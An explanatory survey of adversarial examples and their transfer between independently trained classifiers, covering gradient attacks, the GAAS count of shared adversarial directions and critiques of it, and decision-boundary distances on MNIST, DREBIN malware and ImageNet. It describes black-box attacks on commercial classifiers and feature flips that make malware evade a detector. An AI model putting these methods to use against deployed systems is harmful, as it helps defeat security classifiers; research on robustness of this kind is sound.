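# Adversarial subspaces shared across independently trained neural networks

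## What would it mean for two networks to share an adversarial subspace?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, although a person would not. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). By adding patterns too faint to notice, they made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the day, label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". They also found that some of the altered images that fooled one network fooled a second, even when the second had been trained on different pictures, an effect researchers call transfer.

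Around an ordinary image, the altered versions that fool a network may fill a region with many dimensions, and the regions for different networks may overlap. This could explain why the same altered image can fool more than one network. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) reports about 25 shared directions for one pair of digit-reading networks. But people use the phrase "shared adversarial subspace" for several different claims, and distinguishing them requires some definitions.

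### How to make an adversarial example

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns one of k labels. Nearly all the early work used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. For these images, x holds 784 numbers, one brightness between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and k is 10. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss J(x, y), which is low when the model gives the correct label y a high score and high otherwise.

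The input gradient, ∇ₓJ(x, y), is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with the parameters held fixed. Each entry is the rate at which the loss increases as one pixel brightens. An attacker who knows the model can compute this gradient and change the input in a direction that increases the loss. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the change, measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation r is its Euclidean length, √(r₁² + … + r_d²). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so an ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel change by up to ε at once.

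Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest attack of this sort, the fast gradient sign method. It takes one step, and it has an ℓ2 version as well:

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)) \qquad\text{or}\qquad x^* = x + \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x J(x,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x J(x,y)\rVert_2}$$

Suppose a linear model gives a two-pixel image the score s = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.7 and answers "A" when the score is positive and "B" otherwise. The image x = (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.2, so the model answers A, which we assume is correct. The loss rises as the score falls, so its gradient points along (−3, 4), and a step in that direction darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. With ε = 0.05, the sign version moves each pixel by 0.05, to (0.45, 0.55), and the score falls to −0.15. The ℓ2 version steps 0.05 along the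 unit vector (−0.6, 0.8), to (0.47, 0.54), and the score falls to −0.05. Both steps change the answer to B. A step of the same length along (0.8, 0.6) would leave the score unchanged because it runs parallel to the decision boundary, the line where s = 0.

The sign step lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.05 × 7 = 0.35. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this sum grows with the number of pixels while ε stays fixed. If 784 weights had the same average absolute value as these two, the same step would move the score by about 137. So many inputs and roughly linear behaviour are enough for a model to have adversarial examples, without any unusual curvature.

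For a linear model one step is the best possible. For a curved one it is a guess, and projected gradient descent improves on it by taking many small steps of size α, recomputing the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t,y))\right)$$

The symbol Π means that if a step leaves the allowed region around the original x, the attack moves back to the nearest point inside it. In the two-pixel case, with α = 0.02, the attack visits (0.48, 0.52) and (0.46, 0.54), overshoots to (0.44, 0.56), and returns to (0.45, 0.55), where the single step had landed. On a neural network, the two attacks usually end at different points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that this procedure, started from random points, is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients. It has since become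 the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

A second model, with score 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.3, also gives x a score of 0.2 and answers A. We call this the target model and the first one, whose gradient the attacker used, the source model. (Many papers call the source the "surrogate", including *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023).) The attacker made the ℓ2 example (0.47, 0.54) without looking at the target, but the target gives it a score of −0.04 and answers B, so the example transfers. The two models' loss gradients point almost the same way. The cosine of the angle between them, called their gradient alignment, is 0.96. A third model, with score 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 3.3, also gives x a score of 0.2 and answers A, but its gradient is perpendicular to the source's,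 so the same example leaves its score at 0.2 and does not transfer.

### The first transfer experiments

Before the fast gradient method existed, Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label for each image and searched for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 length that made the network predict it. Their examples therefore sit only just across the source model's boundary. They reported perturbation sizes as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which for MNIST is the ℓ2 length divided by 28.

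The first experiment compared models of different design trained on the same MNIST images. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the adversarial examples built on a network with two layers of 200. The larger network misclassified 6.6% of those built on the smaller one. Random noise of size 0.1, larger than either set of perturbations, caused no errors in either network.

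Then they split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained three networks, here A, B and C. A and B had different layer sizes and trained on the same half. C had A's layer sizes and trained on the other half. The attack started from test images that none of the networks had seen.

| Perturbed images | Tried on | Error at size about 0.06 | Error at size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on A | B (same half) | 26.2% | 98% |
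| Built on A | C (other half) | 5.9% | 43% |
| Built on B | C (other half) | 5.1% | 22% |
| Built on C | A (other half) | 8.2% | 27% |
| Random noise | C | 2.4% | 2.7% |

C misclassified 2.1% of the clean test images, so an error of 5.9% is weak evidence for transfer between training sets. The stronger evidence is in the last column, where the researchers lengthened each perturbation but kept its direction. The error was then 43% for the adversarial direction and 2.7% for noise, a gap that is hard to explain by anything other than the direction.

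Szegedy and colleagues suggested from this that errors occupy small, improbable "pockets" distributed like the rational numbers among the reals, so that every image is near one but random perturbations almost never hit one. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that this doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer, since two networks would need to have pockets in the same places. They proposed that errors instead fill broad regions, which a perturbation can reach if it has a positive component along the gradient of the loss and is large enough.

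"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" plots one network's scores for all ten digits as an image of a 4 is moved a growing distance ε along that network's gradient-sign direction. The scores change in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers hold over a wide, unbroken range of ε. This is direct evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets, though it covers only one line through one image.

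Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that models agree on *which* wrong answer to give because they all resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same data. To test this, they built adversarial examples on a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, and gave them to a linear classifier. The linear classifier gave the same wrong digit on 54.6% of the examples that fooled the maxout network, and on 84.6% of those that fooled both models. Guessing evenly among the nine wrong digits would give 11% agreement on shared errors, although this baseline would be higher if errors were concentrated on a few digits. A radial-basis-function network, which is much less linear and responds only near stored points, still matched the maxout network's wrong digit in 54.3% of their shared errors. Linearity therefore can't fully explain the agreement, as Goodfellow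 and colleagues acknowledged.

In a last test, Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds, and combined them into an ensemble. With ε = 0.25, the ensemble misclassified 91.1% of examples built against all twelve networks and 87.9% of those built against just one, so examples that fooled that one network mostly fooled the others too. This perturbation size is far larger than any in the 2013 experiments, but the researchers defended it because people can still read such digits easily.

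How far beyond neural networks does this go? Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tried five techniques on MNIST:

- neural networks
- logistic regression, a linear model
- support vector machines, here also linear, which place the boundary as far as possible from the training points
- decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no tests on single pixels
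- nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training image

For each technique, Papernot and colleagues trained five models, each on a separate set of 10,000 images. They then built 10,000 adversarial examples on each model and tested them on the other four. Logistic regression was the most vulnerable, with more than 94% of examples misclassified for every pair of models. For neural networks, the rate was at least 49% for every pair. The other three techniques were less vulnerable, which the researchers tentatively attributed to the wide margins of support vector machines and the lack of usable gradients in decision trees and nearest neighbours.

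They then trained one model of each technique on all 50,000 training images and tested each model on adversarial examples built from each technique. Of the examples built on logistic regression, the support vector machine misclassified 91.43% and the decision tree 87.42%. The neural network was the most robust target, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on the source. That range needs some caution, because the attack on decision trees changed the images roughly a tenth as much as the others did, so examples built on the tree had less chance of fooling any model. They also attacked classifiers that they had trained on Amazon's and Google's commercial services. Using 800 queries to build an imitation model, they reached error rates of 96.19% on Amazon's and 88.94% on Google's.

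Transfer is easy to find on MNIST. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a 2017 study by Liu and co-authors that got a mixed result on larger models and data. Untargeted examples, where any wrong answer will do, transferred readily. Targeted examples, built to produce a particular wrong answer, rarely produced that answer in the second model. This fits poorly with the 84.6% agreement on wrong digits, but the tests differ, since the attacker chose which wrong answer to aim for only in the targeted test.

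### The transfer rate

All the percentages so far are raw error rates, which mix transfer with ordinary inaccuracy. For example, Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 data include a linear classifier regularised so heavily that it performed poorly. It misclassified 21.1% of the adversarial examples built on the 100-unit network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the same images without perturbation, so the perturbations did not raise its error rate.

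Tramèr and colleagues therefore filtered their examples before counting. An input enters the count only if both models classified the original correctly and the altered version fools the source:

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{\text{number that also fool the target}}{\text{number that fool the source, with both models right on the original}}$$

Suppose 1,000 adversarial examples fool a source model that classified all the originals correctly. The target model got 100 of those originals wrong and still does after the attack, and it now gets 270 of the other 900 wrong. Its raw error rate is 37%, but the transfer rate is 270/900, or 30%. Examples that the source got wrong before the attack are also excluded, because they don't show that the perturbation had any effect. However, the "fooling rate", which Gu and colleagues give as the most popular measure, divides the number of examples that fool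 both models by the number that fool the source, and their formula does not remove the target's earlier errors. The correction is small when error rates are very high. Amazon's classifier got about 8% of clean digits wrong, which explains little of its 96% error rate on adversarial ones.

A transfer rate can't be interpreted without its perturbation budget, as the jump from 5.9% to 43% in the table shows. The usual experiment also tests only one altered version of each image, so a rate of 90% is compatible with either a wide region of shared errors around every image or a single shared direction.

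### Three claims under one name

**Shared directions at one input.** When the ℓ2 budget for the two-pixel source model is raised from 0.05 to 0.06, two perpendicular steps each flip its prediction, one roughly along (−0.99, 0.14) and the other along (0.14, 0.99). No perpendicular pair did so at 0.05. Only the first step also flips the prediction of the target with gradient alignment 0.96. So at this input and budget, the source has two orthogonal adversarial directions, and the models share one. The number of such directions can be much higher for a 784-pixel image. In the strict sense, an "adversarial subspace" is the space they span.

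"Subspace" is a slightly loose term even for a linear model. A subspace that contains a step also contains its reverse, and in a linear model the reverse of an adversarial step makes the correct answer more secure. The adversarial steps instead fill a wedge on the side where the loss increases. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that point partly *against* the gradient at the original image, and concluded that the subspace view misses some of the variety of attacks. A count limited to directions that point partly along the gradient will omit those perturbations.

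**Sharing can mean that the two models' decision boundaries lie close together.** To measure this, one picks a direction, moves along it from the input until each model changes its answer, and compares the distances. Along the source's gradient, the two toy models switch after 0.040 and 0.042, so their boundaries nearly coincide there. Along (0.14, 0.99), they switch after 0.057 and 0.083. These distances don't depend on the perturbation budget ε. At ε = 0.03, neither model has any adversarial example at this input, but the boundaries are just as close. With a large enough budget, two models can share many adversarial directions even if one boundary is several times farther away than the other.

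**One linear subspace for many inputs and many models.** By far the most ambitious claim is that perturbations from many images and many networks can all be written, approximately, as combinations of a few fixed patterns. Goodfellow and colleagues leaned towards this view when they wrote that perturbations carry over from one clean image to another. Tramèr and colleagues tested the smallest version, a single direction from the average image of one class to the average image of another, and found that it sometimes fools several kinds of model.

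A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so directions shared by two linear models at one image are shared at all of them. A neural network's gradient changes with the image. Two networks could therefore share 25 directions at every image, but an entirely new 25 each time. On MNIST, the shared directions from thirty-odd images would then span all 784 dimensions, and no smaller subspace would contain them. Conversely, the perturbations of two networks might all lie within the same fifty dimensions, even though the directions that fool one network at any given image leave the other's answer unchanged.

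## How was the number of shared directions measured?

The figure of 25 shared directions comes from a procedure that Tramèr and colleagues called the Gradient Aligned Adversarial Subspace method, or GAAS. An ordinary attack searches for one change to an image that fools a model, whereas GAAS searches for as many mutually perpendicular changes as possible, each of which fools the source model on its own. The researchers then test the same changed images on the target model. The changes must be perpendicular because otherwise a slightly tilted version of one successful change could be counted as a new direction.

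### How many directions can there be?

Let g be the gradient of the source model's loss at an image x. A small perturbation r raises the loss by roughly the dot product g·r. Suppose the model starts to misclassify once its loss has risen by some amount γ. To this linear approximation, a perturbation of length ε works if g·r ≥ γ. Dividing both sides by ε‖g‖ turns the left side into the cosine of the angle θ between the perturbation and the gradient:

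$$\cos\theta = \frac{g\cdot r}{\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert} \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert} = \alpha$$

So α is the smallest cosine that will do. When α is close to 1, only perturbations almost exactly along the gradient succeed. When it is small, a perturbation can point a long way off and still work. What remains is a geometry problem: in d dimensions, how many mutually perpendicular unit vectors can all have a cosine of at least α with one fixed vector? Lemma 1 of the 2017 paper gives the answer, where the half-brackets mean rounding down:

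$$k = \min\left\{\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor,\; d\right\}$$

The proof that no larger set exists takes one line. Let r₁, …, r_k be perpendicular unit vectors that all meet the condition. The component of g along each rᵢ is g·rᵢ, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squares of these components cannot add up to more than ‖g‖². Each component is at least α‖g‖, so

$$\lVert g\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} (g\cdot r_i)^2 \;\ge\; k\,\alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2$$

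and therefore k ≤ 1/α². In other words, the gradient has a fixed squared length to divide up, and every direction needs a share of at least α².

Tramèr and colleagues show that a set of this size exists by constructing k perpendicular vectors that all make the same angle with the gradient g. They start with the first k coordinate axes and the unit vector z = (1, …, 1, 0, …, 0)/√k, which has k ones and a cosine of 1/√k with each of those axes. Then they rotate the axes and z together until z points along g. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the rotated axes are still perpendicular to one another, and each has a cosine of 1/√k with the gradient. Since k ≤ 1/α², this cosine is at least α. Scaling each rotated axis to length ε gives the perturbations.

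With k = 2, the two perturbations lie 45° to either side of the gradient. With k = 3, they are arranged like three edges meeting at a cube's corner, with the gradient along the cube's diagonal, 54.7° from each edge. With k = 44, each perturbation is about 81° from the gradient. The cosine of that angle is 1/√44, or about 0.15, so each perturbation raises the loss only about 15% as much as a step of the same length along the gradient.

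Under the linear approximation, rotating the whole set of 44 directions around the gradient gives another set that works equally well, so the particular directions are not special. Because GAAS treats each image separately, testing for one subspace common to many images requires a different method, such as principal component analysis.

A more obvious method takes the gradient first and then looks for the best direction perpendicular to it, but this finds fewer directions than GAAS, which uses many less effective directions in place of the single best one. In a linear model with two classes, the more obvious method finds only the gradient, because every direction perpendicular to it runs parallel to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues met the same problem in a real network when they tried an approximation that includes the curvature of the loss. The curvature was slight, so the best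 perturbation pointed almost exactly along the gradient. The best perturbation perpendicular to it caused no misclassifications, so the method found an average of 1.00 directions.

### Why the count depends on the budget

Putting the definition of α into Lemma 1 gives, before rounding,

$$k \approx \frac{1}{\alpha^2} = \frac{\varepsilon^2\lVert g\rVert^2}{\gamma^2}$$

In a linear model, γ/‖g‖ is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, so the count is (ε / distance)², rounded down. In the two-pixel source model from the previous section, the image is 0.04 from the boundary. The formula gives 1.56 at ε = 0.05, or one direction, and 2.25 at ε = 0.06, or two. That is why a second perpendicular step started to work between those budgets.

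Doubling the budget therefore quadruples the count, until the count reaches the number of pixels. The paper's informal summary mistakenly describes the number of directions as proportional to γ and inversely proportional to ε, which would mean that a larger budget gives an attacker fewer directions.

Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 directions on their fully connected source network at an ℓ2 budget of 5. If that network were exactly linear, it would have about 177 directions at a budget of 10, 14 at 2.8 and 5 at 1.7. The last two budgets are the perturbation sizes in the split-training-set experiment by Szegedy and co-authors, converted to ℓ2 length. Real networks are not exactly linear, so these figures are not predictions, but the count clearly depends on the budget. The figure of 25 shared directions therefore describes only one pair of networks at one budget.

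The loss at which a network changes its classification differs from image to image and isn't known in advance, so Tramèr and colleagues chose γ by trial. They built a set of perturbations for each of several values, ran them all through the source network, and kept the value that produced the most misclassifications. The linear approximation only supplies the candidates, and the published counts include only those that fooled the network. If a set also includes candidates that failed, its members lie more than 81° from the gradient.

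### Results on digits and malware

The main experiment used two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a source model with two hidden layers and a target model with four. A second experiment used convolutional networks of different designs as source and target. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image. The second column of numbers below gives the average count of directions that fooled the source model, and the last column gives how many of those also fooled the target.

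| Networks | Search method | Transfer rate of a single direction | Directions on source | Directions that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | GAAS | 94% | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Fully connected | Approximation with curvature | 95% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Fully connected | Convex optimisation | 17% | 2.58 | 0.45 |
| Convolutional | GAAS | 69% | 15.18 | 2.24 |

The figure of about 25 in Tramèr and colleagues' abstract is the 24.87 in the first row, rounded. Individual images varied widely around the averages, and the most vulnerable had more than 200 adversarial directions on the source network.

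The last row gets much less attention. In the fully connected pair, 56% of the source's directions transferred, but in the convolutional pair only 15% did, which leaves about two shared directions per image. A single gradient step transferred between the two convolutional networks 69% of the time, so the best direction usually transfers between them even though most of the others don't. The paper's claim that models share "a significant fraction" of the space therefore rests mainly on the fully connected pair.

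Geometry gives a reason to expect the other directions to transfer less well. In a set of the largest possible size, each perturbation only just reaches the source's boundary. If the target's gradient has a cosine of c with the source's, the members of the set have an average cosine of c/√k with the target's gradient, so on average they make only c times as much progress on the target as on the source. Tramèr and colleagues chose γ to maximise the count on the source, which favours these marginal perturbations. A smaller set, packed more tightly around the gradient, would probably have had a higher proportion of members that transfer.

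The number of directions that transfer is also different from the maximum number that could fool both models. Suppose a direction fools a linear model if its cosine with the model's gradient is at least α, and two such models have gradients with a cosine of c. Applying the proof of Lemma 1 to the sum of the two unit gradients shows that at most (1 + c)/(2α²) perpendicular directions can fool both models, and a set of that size (rounded down) exists if the space has enough dimensions. Even when the gradients are perpendicular (c = 0), this is half the number that can fool either model alone, so two models with 44 directions each could share 22.

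The researchers chose the directions without using the target model, and this, more than the count of 24.87, makes the result evidence that the networks are similar. If the two models' gradients had been at right angles, perturbations built from the source's gradient would on average have made no progress towards the target's boundary, and hardly any would have transferred.

The convex optimisation method did worse for a different reason. A network built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, is exactly linear within each of many small regions. The method searches only the region around the original image, where it can solve for an adversarial example exactly. It then looks for a new solution perpendicular to the first, and repeats until none exists. On the source network it found at least one example for 93% of images,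 and 47 directions for the most vulnerable image, but for 70% of images none of the directions transferred. On the four-layer network it found no examples within the budget, although the fast gradient method always succeeded there. The low transfer rate may be due to the small size of the perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues note that this method can find smaller ones than the gradient method does, and a perturbation that barely crosses one model's boundary is less likely to cross another's.

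The researchers used a different method for malware because they described each Android app in the DREBIN dataset by 1,000 yes-or-no features, which an attack can flip but can't change by small amounts. They used the model's derivatives to score how strongly each feature pushes the prediction towards the wrong answer, then sorted the highest-scoring features into groups of at most ten with roughly equal total scores. Flipping all the features in one group makes one perturbation, and the perturbations are perpendicular because no feature belongs to two groups.

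At least one group fooled the source model for 89% of the apps. On average 42 groups did, and 22 of those also fooled the target. Flipping ten random features caused no more errors than the models made on unaltered apps, so the choice of features mattered. The close similarity to the numbers for digits is probably a coincidence, since the two experiments used different budgets and search methods. The 1,000 features could be divided into at most 100 full groups of ten, and the researchers had picked those features out of about 500,000 for their influence on the classification. They also didn't check that the altered malware still worked as malware.

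### A cone, not a subspace

"Subspace" is not strictly the right word for what GAAS finds, because every subspace contains the zero vector, and adding zero to an image does not change the model's prediction. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), a follow-up by Tramèr and several of the same co-authors, makes this point and proposes "cone" instead, adding that the cone's dimension varies with ε. The bigger problem is that a true subspace would also contain the reverse of every adversarial step, and in a two-class linear model the reversed step is harmless.

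In the linear picture, the adversarial directions are those whose angle to the gradient has a cosine of at least α. They form a very wide cone around the gradient. Successful perturbations fill only the far end of the cone, since any of them becomes harmless if shrunk enough. A similar shape appears in *The Odds are Odd* (2019), which proposes a statistical test for detecting adversarial examples. It reports that the best perturbations define rays along which a network's internal features move at a nearly constant rate, and conjectures that such perturbations lie inside an "adversarial cone".

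GAAS measures the width of a cone like this by the number of perpendicular vectors that fit inside it. The figures 25 and 44 are these counts, not dimensions in the usual sense. The cone has some width in every direction, so on MNIST it is a 784-dimensional region, however narrow. A cone that holds 44 perpendicular vectors reaches out to 81° from its axis, but random noise still almost never falls inside it. In 784 dimensions, almost every random direction is within a few degrees of perpendicular to the cone's axis, and only about one in 90,000 would fall inside the cone.

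Tramèr and colleagues also tested whether combinations of their directions are adversarial, by sampling random perturbations of length 5 from the space the directions span. For the fully connected pair, these perturbations fooled the source model 99% of the time and the target model 89% of the time. For the convolutional pair, the rates were 80% and 63%.

These results are hard to reconcile with a true subspace in a nearly linear model. Sampling evenly from the whole span would include as many reversed directions as forward ones, and with 44 directions the linear approximation predicts a success rate of about one in six. Either the networks are far from linear at this budget, or the samples combined the directions with positive weights only. The second explanation fits the numbers well. A positive mixture, scaled to the full length, always has at least as large a cosine with the gradient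 as the separate directions do, and a typical random mixture is only 30° to 37° from the gradient. This would explain why 63% of the random mixtures fooled the convolutional target when only 15% of the individual directions did. It would also mean that most of the samples came from the middle of the cone, so the high success rates would be good evidence that there are no gaps between the directions but would add little to the evidence that the shared region is wide.

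### Does clipping spoil the count?

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) object to the measurement because clipping changes the direction of a perturbation. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so Tramèr and colleagues clipped them, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. For example, the perturbations (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but on two black pixels, clipping turns the second into (1, 0), because a black pixel can't get any darker. The angle between the two then drops from 90° to 45°. MNIST is poorly suited to this measurement because more than 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly black or exactly white.

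Paiton and colleagues built GAAS perturbations for 100 MNIST images and measured the angles between them after clipping. No pair was still exactly perpendicular. They concluded that the 2017 counts rest on "ill-defined subspaces".

Lemma 1 is surprisingly sensitive to whether the directions are exactly 90° apart. A perturbation can combine a small step along the gradient with a much larger step perpendicular to it, in proportions that give the result a cosine of 0.15 with the gradient. There are 783 mutually perpendicular choices for the larger step, and any two of the resulting perturbations are 88.7° apart. Relaxing the right angle by 1.3° thus raises the possible count from 44 to 783. Every clipped example that fooled a network is still a real adversarial example, and the transfer results remain valid, but after clipping the count no longer measures the cone's width and could easily overstate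 it. This objection doesn't apply to the DREBIN counts, because flipping separate groups of features needs no clipping.

Paiton and colleagues propose an alternative that enforces the pixel limits and the right angles during the search. It finds the shortest adversarial perturbation, then the shortest one perpendicular to that, and so on, with no fixed limit on length. They stopped the search at 50 directions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it reached 50 for all 100 test images. On MNIST it found fewer than 30 for over 95% of images, which the researchers attribute to the pixel values being so close to their limits.

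The "fewer than 30" and the 44 from GAAS are not directly comparable because the two methods count different things. A search that takes the shortest perturbation first makes the best direction unavailable to later perturbations, as the approximation with curvature did. In an exactly linear classifier with ten classes, this search would find at most nine directions, one for each wrong class. Finding 50 on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on the boundary's curvature, whereas a GAAS count can be large even if the boundary is flat.

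The CIFAR-10 result is still better evidence than the MNIST result that a single network has many adversarial directions, because its perturbations are much smaller. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.25 along the tenth direction cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from 95% to about 10%. That is an average change of roughly one brightness level out of 255 per colour value. The MNIST budget of 5 is enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white, or to shift all 784 by 0.18 of that range. Paiton and colleagues also retrained their MNIST models from five random seeds and found similar numbers of directions each time, but they did not test whether one model's directions fool another.

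### Larger images

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* applied GAAS to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Attacks on ImageNet are usually bounded in the ℓ∞ norm, so the paper first adapted GAAS to that norm, which the earlier paper had left as an open problem. In this version, every perturbation changes each pixel value by exactly ε, up or down. The perturbations differ only in which values follow the sign of the gradient and which go against it.

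For four directions, the method divides the pixels at random into four equal blocks. The first perturbation matches the gradient's sign everywhere except in block one, where it has the opposite sign. The second does the same with block two, and so on. Any two perturbations agree on half the pixels and disagree on the other half, so their dot product is zero, and each matches the gradient's sign on 75% of the pixels. Larger sets use regular Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of +1s and −1s with perpendicular rows and equal row sums. For 100 directions, each perturbation matches the gradient's sign on 55% of the pixels. The alignment again falls as 1/√k, and the paper proves that no construction can do better.

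The researchers ran this search on 500 correctly classified images with Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network, at budgets of 4, 10 and 16 brightness levels. They limited the search to 100 directions per image and found more than 50 for 30% of the images. Large counts on a single network therefore also occur outside MNIST, but this experiment did not test whether any of the directions transfer.

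GAAS counts only the adversarial directions it can find using the gradient, so it can undercount them when the gradient is misleading. This happened with a version of Inception v3 that had trained on one-step adversarial examples. At the two larger budgets, about 80% of the images had no adversarial direction aligned with the gradient, and most of the others had 90 or more. The images with none were not necessarily safe, because training had distorted the gradient close to each image so that it no longer pointed towards the nearby errors. In the same paper, one-step examples built on a different network, Inception v4, produced an error rate of 36.3% on this model, compared with 26.6% for those built from its own gradient.

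The cone can also be measured without using sets of perpendicular directions. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) calls a subspace "adversarially viable" if at least one direction in it is well enough aligned with the gradient, a much weaker condition than requiring every direction to work. A random subspace of k dimensions typically contains a direction whose cosine with the gradient is about √(k/d). On MNIST, a random subspace needs about 18 dimensions to reach a cosine of 0.15, so most random 18-dimensional subspaces would intersect a cone wide enough for 44 perpendicular directions. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) directly tests the trade-off between the number of dimensions and the perturbation budget. In one experiment on MNIST, the attack could change only a random subset of the pixels. Success was plotted against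 budget for different numbers of pixels, and the curves came closer together after a rescaling that depends on the number of dimensions. Both papers study how easily an attacker can find one model's errors, and neither counts directions shared by two models.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) comes closest to counting shared directions on colour photographs. Kariyappa and Qureshi applied GAAS to ensembles of five networks and report fewer adversarial directions when training had pushed the members' gradients apart, as one would expect if shared directions account for much of an ensemble's weakness. But they counted directions that mislead the ensemble's combined prediction, and a perturbation can do that without fooling every member.

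No one appears to have published a count, on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, of how many perpendicular directions found on one network also fool a second. No one seems to have repeated the MNIST experiment with perturbations that stay perpendicular after clipping, either. The evidence for many shared directions at a single input still comes from three pairs of networks, two on MNIST and one on DREBIN. One of the MNIST pairs shared only about two directions.

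## Do separately trained networks draw their decision boundaries in the same place?

A direction can fool two networks only if both of their decision boundaries lie within the perturbation budget along it. Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between the boundaries separately, since a count of shared directions doesn't show it. They found that the boundaries nearly coincide on handwritten digits. An earlier study of ImageNet photographs seems to conflict with this result. It found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, although most adversarial examples still transferred.

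### Two distances along one line

Start at an input x and move along a direction u of length 1. The *minimum distance* is how far one has to go before a model f changes its answer:

$$D_u(f,x) = \min\{\,t>0 : f(x+tu)\neq f(x)\,\}$$

The *inter-boundary distance* is the gap between two models' boundaries along the same line:

$$I_u(f_1,f_2,x) = \lvert D_u(f_1,x) - D_u(f_2,x)\rvert$$

Tramèr and colleagues chose three directions for each test image. The "legitimate" direction leads to the nearest test image with a different label. The adversarial direction leads to an adversarial example built on the source model, and the random direction leads to an image of uniformly random pixels that the source model puts in a different class. They moved along each direction in steps of 0.05 and averaged the ℓ2 distances over the test set. They did this for logistic regression, a support vector machine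 and a fully connected neural network, using each as the source and all three kinds as targets.

For most pairs of models and most directions, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the source model's boundary. With logistic regression as the source, the boundary was about 4 from the image in the legitimate direction, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from it. In the adversarial direction, the neural network's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 from that one. The boundaries were closest to the image in the adversarial direction and farthest in the random direction, which fits the observation that noise rarely causes errors.

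Agreement is least surprising in the legitimate direction, because two models that correctly label images of different classes at the two ends of a line must both change their prediction somewhere between them. In the adversarial direction, the second model need not change its prediction, so the gap of 0.32 is better evidence of similarity.

The pattern also held for ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels) and for the DREBIN malware data. The researchers let DREBIN's yes-or-no features take fractional values because the line search would otherwise have been too coarse. The measured lines therefore run mostly through feature values that no real app can have.

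The support vector machine was an exception, with much larger gaps in the adversarial direction when it was the source. Tramèr and colleagues think this is probably because their implementation trained a separate classifier to tell each digit from all the others, which changed the problem that the attack had to solve.

### Transfer by overshooting

The attack on the source network used a step of length 5, which crosses that network's boundary after 1.64 on average. If the second network's boundary is 0.32 further on, the step crosses it after 1.96, with about 60% of its length left. An attack that stopped just past the first boundary would fool the second network only if the second boundary happened to be nearer. This explains why the smallest perturbations in the 2013 experiments transferred much better once the researchers lengthened them.

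These averages allow for many exceptions. If the source's distance plus the gap averages 1.96, the sum could in principle exceed 5 for up to 39% of images, though the 94% transfer rate between two similar networks suggests that this is much rarer. The distance of 1.64 is also hard to reconcile with the count of 44 directions, since a linear model that far from its boundary would have only nine at this budget. Part of the discrepancy may come from images unusually close to the boundary, which greatly raise the average count. The counts also came from a shallower network.

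### Nearly perpendicular gradients

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five publicly available ImageNet networks: VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three ResNets, which share a design but differ in depth. They computed each network's gradient at 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. For every pair of networks, including pairs of ResNets, the average cosine between their gradients was between 0.01 and 0.04, an angle of 88° or 89°.

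They then built untargeted adversarial examples on each network and tested them on the other four. The size in the table is the root-mean-square change per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The last column gives the range over all pairs of different networks or, for noise, over the five networks.

| Change to the photograph | Size | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised over many steps, small | 1.2–1.6 | 0–16% |
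| Optimised over many steps, large | about 23 | 61–95% |
| One step along the gradient | about 23 | 75–93% |
| Gaussian noise | about 24 | 14–33% |

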